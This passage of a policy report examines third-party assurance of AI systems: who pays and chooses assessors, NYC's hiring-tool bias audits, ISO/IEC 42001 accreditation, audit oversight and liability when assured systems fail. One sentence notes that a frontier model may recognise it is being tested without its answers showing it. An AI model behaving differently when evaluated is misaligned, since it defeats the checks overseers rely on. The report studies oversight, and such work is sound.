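New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify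 candidates. Employers hire the auditors themselves, as factories did in Gujarat.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists duties to commission the audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but no duty to reach a particular ratio.

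For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such a tool and the law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their tool is in scope.

The city's definition makes it easy for an employer to conclude that its tool does not need an audit. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer could let software score 10,000 applicants and avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than work experience. Outsiders have no practical way to check this. An employer that expects an embarrassing result has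 a reason to interpret the definition narrowly, so the published audits may make the tools in use look better than they are.

In Gujarat, too, roughly 30% of the factories sent the regulator no audit in each year of the trial, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them. The new arrangement made no clear difference to that share. Changing who pays the assessor can improve the audits that take place, but it does not get companies to have an audit if they are avoiding one.

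New York's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

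Those 17 problems don't prove that auditors who depend on employers do poor work, because employers may have caused some of them, for instance by publishing too little of a sound audit. Comparing a published summary with the law's requirements also can't show whether a tool is more biased than its auditor reported. Somebody would have to repeat the calculations on the employers' records, as the engineers in Gujarat remeasured the pollution. New York's experience therefore provides little evidence about who should pay the assessor, though it provides a lot about the effects of a narrow definition and a passive regulator.

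The city has begun to work on enforcement. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and reported that the department had gained money, staff and a research division. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The department can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, and more staff can help it catch more defective audits, but an employer can still avoid the audit requirement by giving a tool's score a little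 less weight.

### How limited access narrows the findings

A company that does not choose its assessor can still influence the result by deciding what the assessor may see. According to Brundage and colleagues, when developers of frontier models give assessors more access than customers have, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes.

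The recruitment software shows what an assessor could learn from each kind of access. The findings in the table are invented.

| Access | What the assessor might find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Two CVs that differ only in the name get different scores | The cause, and any bias that appears only with CVs nobody tried |
| Model internals | The model lowers the scores of people with career breaks, which hurts more women than men | Whether staff knew, and how employers use the scores |
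| Staff and records | An engineer reported the problem in March and a manager released the software anyway | Faults that nobody at the company noticed or wrote down |

An assessor who sees only the software's outputs might truthfully report finding no difference in how it treated 2,000 pairs of CVs. A customer could easily read this as proof that the software is fair. The report should therefore state what the assessor asked to see and what the developer refused to show.

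Internals matter more for frontier models, because they may show that a model has recognised a test even when its answers give no sign of it. Records can show whether the developer ran an earlier test, disliked the result and left it out. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. This is one reason their AI Assurance Levels tie greater confidence to deeper access.

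Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the assessor's team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, to protect the developer's secrets. An AI tool could also summarise documents that the developer will not hand over. The assessor would have to trust the summary, so somebody independent should test the tool on documents whose contents the assessor already knows.

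Assessors' access also affects whether payment reform would work. A developer that has to accept an assessor it did not choose may answer only the questions it is obliged to. A regulator that assigns assessors therefore needs to give them a legal right to examine the model and the records and to question staff.

### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues recommend alternatives to payment by the audited company, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The White House Accord requires none of this and leaves each signatory to appoint its own auditor.

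| Remedy | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Common funding pool | A harsh report does not cost the assessor its fee | A company that still chooses can pick a lenient firm |
| Assignment by a regulator | The company cannot shop for an assessor or dismiss a strict one | The regulator may choose badly or favour certain firms |
| Disclosure of financial ties | Readers can treat a report with suitable caution | The assessor still wants to keep the client |
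| Cooling-off periods | Assessors have less reason to please a possible employer | Experts are scarce, and some may refuse the work |
| Publication rights | The company cannot bury a bad report | The assessor may soften the report to keep the client |

Only the first two remove the assessor's dependence on the company. The evidence for them is strong but comes from a single trial, which combined them with repeat checks and better pay. They are also rare. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Even milder reforms meet resistance. When the United States tightened its rules on company audits in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, spoke in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat did require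 regular changes of auditor, and its auditors still filed false reports.

The fee paid from a pool must also cover the cost of honest work. The trial paid auditors nearly twice what factories had paid them, because the old price did not cover it. If AI developers paid a levy into a pool and then lobbied to keep the levy low, assessors would again have to do less than an honest assessment requires. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They called these figures far from definitive, and nobody can yet make a similar estimate for frontier AI.

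Publication rights would be cheaper and quicker to introduce. New York's law required employers to publish summaries of their audits, and without those summaries the Comptroller's staff could not have found what DCWP had missed. HireVue, by contrast, made readers of its audit sign a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

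Assignment and pooled funding work best for ordinary systems such as recruitment software, where many firms can do the assessment and a second firm can repeat it. For frontier models, the regulator might draw three qualified firms at random and let the developer reject one for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. This uses some of the developer's knowledge of which firms are competent without letting it pick a favourite.

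Making assessors independent would not fix an audit that examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September 2026 that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so even an assessor chosen at random and paid by the city could follow the law exactly and miss discrimination against older applicants.

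The Center for Democracy and Technology also describes proposals to place outside assessors inside AI companies. These assessors would see far more of the staff and records than a visitor could, but they might come to share the company's outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Regular rotation and a salary from outside the company would reduce this risk, but assessors would lose some of the knowledge that made their placement useful.

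### A trial for AI assessors

A city or state that requires audits of hiring tools could run a trial that separates choosing the assessor from paying it, which the Gujarat trial could not do. It would divide 240 audits at random into four groups of 60:

| | Developer pays | Common pool pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses the assessor** | 60 audits | 60 audits |
| **Regulator draws the assessor by lot** | 60 audits | 60 audits |

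The fee, the access and the chance of a repeat check would be the same in every group. With each developer's permission, researchers would plant a fault, such as a rule that lowers the scores of people with long career breaks, in the copy of the tool that the assessor tests. The assessor would know only that the study concerned the quality of audits. The developer's staff who deal with the assessor would not know about the fault, so they would respond to a bad finding as they normally do. The faulty copy would not be used on real applicants.

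The main measure would be the share of final reports that leave out the fault. If 30% of reports left it out when developers chose the assessor and 15% did when the regulator chose, a trial with 120 audits in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 240 audits could also be used to compare the two ways of paying. The trial would need more audits if a few firms conducted most of them, because reports from the same firm tend to be similar.

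Six months later, researchers could measure bias in the versions that employers use, as the survey in Gujarat measured pollution. If assessors drawn by lot reported more faults and the tools then improved, there would be a strong case for no longer letting developers choose their assessors. If the source of payment made no difference once the regulator chose the assessor, governments could avoid running a pool. And if every group missed the fault equally often, the assessors would need better methods or training, and changing who hires them would achieve little.

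There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups like these. A regulator could instead have two teams assess each major release, one chosen by the developer and one drawn by lot. Both would have the same access and the same amount of time, and each would file its report before seeing the other's. After several years, the regulator could compare how many serious problems each kind of team had reported and how many failures it had missed that were discovered later.

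## Does accreditation make assessors and practitioners more reliable?

A buyer who cannot judge an AI system usually cannot judge its assessor either. Accreditation, personal certificates and professional registers can help, because someone with more expertise checks the assessor first. This check may improve assessors' work, or it may only identify those who were already good.

Accreditation can help a buyer choose between assessors even if it doesn't change anyone's work. Suppose 50 of 100 assessors are careful and 50 are careless, and 30 of the careful ones and 10 of the careless ones gain accreditation. Three-quarters of the accredited assessors are then careful, compared with a third of the others. This benefit disappears if the law requires every assessor to be accredited and the careless ones learn how to pass.

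### The chain from UKAS to the company

The best-developed chain of approval in AI is for management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs an activity. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out the requirements for AI management systems and is intended for organisations that provide or use AI products and services (ISO/IEC, 2023).

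| Who checks | What they check | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| A national accreditation body, such as UKAS | A certification body, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| The certification body | A company's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The company | Its AI systems | Criteria that the company sets |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI because, as ISO/IEC (2025) explains, auditors need specialised knowledge to check how a company handles problems such as data quality. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) has turned both standards into a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Beside each clause, the certifier writes which of its documents meets the requirement, and NABCB's assessors record whether they agree.

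Many of the clauses concern impartiality. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or do their internal audits under any name. A consultant who has advised a company should normally wait two years before auditing it. Companies still choose and pay their certifiers, and certification bodies may still run public courses and check whether a client is ready for its audit. BSI, for instance, offers training, a pre-certification assessment and certification, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

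The rules on competence are more specific to AI. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI and of auditing, but only the team as a whole needs technical knowledge of the client's activity. In an audit of the pneumonia tool's developer, one auditor might understand image recognition and another might know hospitals. Together they must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

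Documents show only what a certification body intends to do, so accreditation bodies also watch its auditors at work. In September 2025 UKAS was conducting these witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were close to completing its pilot and 12 more were applying. That November, BSI (2025) announced that it had become the first to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. ISOQAR had followed by March 2026 (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026), and LRQA has also gained it. The pilot is now over and UKAS handles applications as routine work, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

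### What the certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an independent body examined how a company governs its AI and found that it met the standard. Auditors of the pneumonia tool's developer could ask who approves a new version, how staff assess its risks and what they did after the last complaint. This is useful to a hospital because a developer that can't answer will probably handle a future fault badly.

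But the auditors do not have to test the tool itself. The certification company TÜV NORD distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001 from a technical standard that specifies how to design an individual AI system. A developer could set itself a sensitivity target of 80%, test the tool properly, record that it met the target and keep its certificate, even though many radiologists would reject the tool.

The certificate may also cover less of the company than a buyer expects. The AIQI Consortium, an international group that works on quality infrastructure for AI, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a company can certify a single department. A hospital should therefore check that the scope printed on the certificate includes the team that built its tool. The FAQ also says that a new company may qualify before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable policies and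 procedures are in place. Such a company may have little experience of using them.

A thorough auditor can confirm that a developer monitors for drift, but has no agreed measure of whether the monitoring is good enough. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully addresses drift or consistent performance when a developer retrains a model. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance visits, and the developer may replace the model many times in that period.

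Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 covers only a firm's audits of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, not its other work. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) reports a warning from Esther Mallowah of ICAEW that people sometimes assume the standard applies to every AI audit. If an accredited certification body also sold a bias audit of recruitment software, the employer could not treat its accreditation as evidence of that audit's quality.

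### Why Britain put people first

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government called the quality of assurance services in the British market unclear and cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. To raise the quality of assessors, it considered certifying the processes they use, accrediting their firms, and certifying or registering individual practitioners. It left the certification of AI products out of scope.

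Process certification would put a quality mark on a particular procedure, such as a bias audit, so that customers could expect similar work from different providers. But experts have not settled how to do many of these checks, so a mark could falsely suggest agreement, and it would make a method harder to improve. Assessors also combine procedures differently for each client. Certification could also be slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, a scheme for the security of computing products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the price.

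Accrediting firms would give customers an internationally recognised mark of competence. The government doubted that anyone could yet write general requirements for firms whose services differ so much. It thought accredited certification of management systems was the most feasible option for now, though the standards behind it were few and narrow.

That left professionalisation as the most promising route in the near term. It does not need an agreed method for every kind of test, since a skilled person can choose a method to suit the system. Britain also had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which has set a professional standard for a field with similar problems. Even so, the government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body. It wanted a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first, and suggested starting with AI auditing as a specialism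 because it is relatively mature.

Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute shows that those skills will be hard to certify. Auditors need to understand risks, law and the sector they work in, and to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. One specialist told ICAEW that evaluating autonomous vehicles is very different from examining HR systems or cancer-detection tools. A single qualification for all three would have to be general, so a buyer would still need to ask about the assessor's experience in the relevant field.

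### The consortium led by BCS

The government convened its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it. The other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group. BCS lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

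- a framework of skills and competencies for AI assurance
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration
- requirements for the information that assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work across borders
- recommendations on how the profession should grow and gain formal recognition

At the launch, the field had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In September, Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, said that career routes were still developing and that the consortium would help build "some of the foundations" of the profession (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026). At the end of November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) described delivery of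 the roadmap as "well underway" and noted that the National Physical Laboratory had opened a Centre for AI Measurement. The consortium has until about June 2027 to finish its first-year tasks.

The work on access to information may matter as much as the code, because even a highly qualified assessor cannot find a fault in records that the developer withholds. But the code will be voluntary, and the roadmap contains only a commitment to explore ways to get companies to follow good practice on sharing information.

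### Credentials on sale now

Practitioners can already earn credentials without waiting for the consortium. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional credential, and ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers Advanced in AI Audit. Both credentials are based on multiple-choice exams.

When the roadmap appeared, none of the available credentials came from a UKAS-accredited body, according to the UK government. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited two schemes run by the certification company PECB for people who audit or implement ISO/IEC 42001 management systems. UKAS assessed PECB against ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. PECB (2026) says it is the first in the world to gain UKAS accreditation for this kind of certificate.

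| Credential | What the exam covers | Experience required | Can a holder lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional | How AI works, the relevant laws, and how to govern its development and use | None | Yes, for misconduct or for failing to keep up continuing education |
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques | An existing audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's CISA, which normally takes five years' experience | Yes, for breaking ISACA's code of ethics |
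| PECB, ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | How to plan and carry out an audit of an AI management system | Several years' work, including time spent auditing, for the full grade | Yes; ISO/IEC 17024 requires rules for suspension and withdrawal |

These credentials give employers some evidence of knowledge and, in ISACA's case, of auditing experience. None of the exams requires candidates to find a hidden fault in a working model. Accreditation of PECB's schemes shows that PECB runs them competently and impartially, but not that certified auditors miss fewer problems than other auditors.

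An AI assessor who loses a credential can go on selling assessments, whereas a British doctor who is struck off the medical register can no longer practise. BCS wants "sanctions with teeth" for technology professionals, according to ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*. Until the law reserves some work for registered people, such penalties will depend on buyers checking the register.

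### What the public wants

In a YouGov survey for BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), 85% of UK adults thought registration and an independent code of conduct should be compulsory for IT professionals whose systems affect the public, as they are for doctors and lawyers. For AI jobs with a high impact on people's lives, 82% wanted chartered or registered staff. Three-quarters said registration would make them trust a professional more, though only 21% said "a lot more". YouGov surveyed 2,202 adults online on 6 and 7 August 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the UK.

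BCS commissioned the survey and would gain from the policy it supports. It already runs a register, which the report recommends to public employers. It also now leads a consortium that considers a register a likely way to show that people follow the code. The survey asked about IT professionals in general, not about assessors. Its comparison with doctors and lawyers may have encouraged agreement, and people might have answered differently if they had been told what registration would cost.

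Respondents were less united on who should uphold standards. They could choose more than one option, and half chose an independent professional body, 46% the government and 41% a dedicated digital or AI regulator. These answers show that registration would be popular, which may help a government to introduce it, but an opinion poll cannot establish whether registered people do better work.

### URAC's other meaning of accreditation

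Like the American College of Radiology, the independent healthcare accreditor URAC uses "accreditation" to mean approval of an organisation. According to URAC (2025), it launched a programme in September 2025 to accredit organisations that develop or use AI for healthcare. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary this is closer to certification, because URAC approves the developers and users of AI rather than their assessors.

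Developers seeking accreditation must send information about their training data and governance to URAC. URAC also considers how they test a system before use, deal with drift and tell customers about its limitations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. URAC removes the applicant's name before an independent board reviews the application, so that a famous company gains no advantage.

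URAC awarded its first health care AI accreditations to three organisations in August 2026, according to HIT Consultant's *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (2026). Guidehealth helps health plans connect patients with care programmes, RediMinds is a technology consultancy and SandsRx is a specialist pharmacy (Raths, *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation*). URAC accredited Guidehealth and RediMinds as both developers and users of AI, and SandsRx as a user.

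URAC promises more in its marketing than its terms support. Its *Health Care AI* tells developers that accreditation helps them show their products "meet the highest standards for safety". Elsewhere, URAC says that accreditation confirms conformance with its process and governance standards but does not certify that a system is safe or effective. Hospitals should rely on the second statement.

### Evidence from hospitals, factories and breast implants

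Nobody has published a good comparison of accredited and unaccredited AI assessors. Older fields have better evidence, but most of it is about accredited or certified organisations rather than the people who check them.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that state agencies had inspected instead, using data on more than four million patients aged 65 or over. Among patients admitted for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. This difference did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes. The death rate after common operations was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted a slightly smaller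 share of medical patients, but patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected hospitals.

This was an observational study, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. It also compared one kind of inspection with another, so it cannot show that inspection is useless. But it gives hospitals little reason to expect much better results from a private accreditor than from a state inspector.

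Workplace safety certification is a closer match for ISO/IEC 42001 because it also covers a management system. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied US workplaces certified to the OHSAS 18001 safety standard. Certified workplaces had better safety records than others even before certification. The researchers also compared them with similar uncertified workplaces over time and found that certification was followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses.

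The study followed workplaces before and after certification, so it could test separately whether safer employers seek certificates and whether employers become safer after getting one. Data from a single point in time could not distinguish the two. The study found evidence for both. It could not rule out that some managers had decided to spend more on safety anyway and sought the certificate as part of that effort. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from the outside auditor and how much from the new routines.

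The result is encouraging for AI management systems, but certification may do more for AI systems whose errors come to light, such as the pneumonia tool, than for those whose errors stay hidden. An employer soon knows when a worker has broken an arm, and a better reporting system can help the employer fix the hazard that caused it. The developer of recruitment software usually doesn't find out when the software has made a mistake.

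The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how a certified manufacturer can deceive its assessor. PIP secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants had ruptured. TÜV Rheinland has said that PIP deceived it too.

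A single scandal can show which kind of fraud the procedure could not detect, but not how often certification fails, because nobody hears about the frauds that an auditor's visits deterred. An official authority had designated the assessor, and the assessor had approved the quality system, but neither step involved testing the product on sale. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by showing auditors test reports for one version of a model and selling another. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices without warning at least once every five years. An AI auditor could make the equivalent check more often and more cheaply by confirming that customers are using the version the developer tested.

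### An overseer for assessors

Pollution auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they were qualified and could be struck off. A package of reforms that included repeat measurements stopped them. This supports the idea of a body that inspects assessors' finished work, as the PCAOB does for US company auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour such a body for frontier AI.

The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets their standards and reviews a selection of completed audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The companies and brokers whose audits it oversees fund it through a levy, so its income does not depend on pleasing auditors. UKAS also assesses firms regularly and can withdraw accreditation, but its role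 is narrower. PECB describes it as "not a regulating, policing, monitoring or standards-defining body".

In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those auditing companies listed in the United States. Auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Countries did not refuse at random, but the comparison over time makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were simply better from the start.

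Some audits are still poor despite inspections. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors often choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Firms can also find out which audits will be inspected. Former PCAOB employees gave the accounting firm KPMG secret lists of audits due for inspection, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An overseer of AI assessors would have to keep its inspection plans from firms that hire its former staff.

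Overseeing AI assessors is harder than overseeing auditors, because PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards and with the company's accounts. An overseer could check whether an assessor of a frontier model ran the tests it reported and whether the results support its conclusion, but could not easily judge whether those were the right tests. If the overseer punished every departure from an early standard, assessors might stop looking for dangers that the standard omits.

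*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in sensitive uses, especially critical national infrastructure. UKAS could then approve the firms that meet them. The institute has the technical staff that UKAS lacks, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use its testing software, Inspect.

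Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the proposal would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. The institute has no legal power to make a developer share a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. An overseer that depends on developers' goodwill would struggle to check assessors who had reported too little about those developers. The plan also focuses on approving firms before they win work, whereas the evidence from Gujarat and the PCAOB favours checking the work afterwards.

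For ordinary systems, UKAS or a similar body could start by rechecking a few dozen completed assessments a year. A second team would test the same version of the software, and the overseeing body would publish how often each firm had missed a serious fault. Including some unaccredited firms, with their consent, would provide the comparison with accredited firms that AI now lacks. If accredited firms missed serious faults just as often, the accreditation body would need to change what it examines before any government made accreditation compulsory.

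## Who answers when an assured system fails?

Suppose the hospital's pneumonia tool misses a case and the patient becomes seriously ill. People may have to answer for this in three ways. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, such as the radiology manager's duty to check how many cases the tool missed each month. Accountability means having to explain what happened and face consequences, so the clinical director might have to explain the missed case to the board and could lose the post. Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce, such as the hospital's duty to compensate a patient for its staff's negligence.

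Official definitions of accountability differ. NTIA notes that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, separates accountability from responsibility and liability, while a list of terms agreed by the United States and the EU describes accountability as an "allocated responsibility". NTIA adds that accountability may require enforceable consequences. A responsibility matrix only records who should do what and includes no such consequences.

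### How nobody ends up answering

The hospital in the earlier assurance case used its tool only on upright films. Suppose a radiographer labels a bedside film as upright, the tool gives the film a low score, and the film waits 30 hours in the queue. The developer points out that the tool's operating limits exclude bedside films. The hospital replies that the software gave no warning about an unusual image. Managers blame the radiographer, who was covering two rooms that night. The assessor says its report covered only upright films.

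All these statements may be true. If each party has to show only that it did its own task, nobody has to explain why the whole arrangement failed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in 1996. The patient also has to prove a case against organisations that hold nearly all the evidence.

### Blame and the nearest operator

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when someone does take the blame, it is often the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

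One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, then failed to recover from a stall. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although French investigators also criticised the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training, and Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type.

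Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but no certificate covers how well people take over in practice. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. A certificate for the pneumonia tool could likewise leave the blame with the radiologist who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

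Operators are not always blamed. Elish cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Investigators had traced the fault to the machine before the accidents became widely known, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test because Elish wrote about it before the legal case was over. In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's own automatic braking while that software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

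Much of what followed fits Elish's argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which settled privately with the victim's family. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

But the safety driver had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was that she was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising drivers poorly, and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The driver could probably have prevented this death, but only Uber could have changed the conditions that made such a lapse likely. Elish's argument therefore explains the one-sided punishment better than it explains the crash.

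### Deciding in advance who answers

British financial regulators make firms name the people who answer for each part of the business. Banks have had to do this since 2016, under rules written after the financial crisis. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but must first prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

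Regulators have already applied these rules to a computer system failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager who buys an AI system could likewise be asked whether they obtained enough assurance of the developer's claims. However, naming a manager who has no power to delay a launch can create a new crumple zone.

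Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only after a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives as the "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over within a set time if the car asks them to. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

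This immunity would protect the owner of an authorised car in a crash like the one in Tempe, but it would not have protected Uber's safety driver, because it does not cover prototypes that still need human supervision.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the developer and the deployer. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A deployer that puts its own name on a system, changes it substantially or uses it for a new high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the maximum is lower for small firms.

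| Arrangement | Who answers | For what | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK rules for senior managers | A named person | Failing to take reasonable steps | Applies only to financial firms |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The company behind the vehicle | How the vehicle drives itself | Leaves out cars that need supervision |
| EU AI Act | Developer and deployer, separately | Breaking their own duties | Both may comply and the system may still cause harm |

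The British vehicle law deals best with the problem of many hands, because it makes one company responsible for all of the system's driving. This arrangement is harder to copy for the pneumonia tool, because the developer cannot control how a hospital labels films or how many radiologists it employs.

The AI Act also gives injured people no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive such rules. One Green member compared AI with other products, giving the example of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

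### Product liability from 9 December 2026

EU consumers have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. They have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product.

The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Germany's version applies to apps and AI systems from that date and lets consumers claim for lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). A developer remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from its updates or its failure to supply a needed security update.

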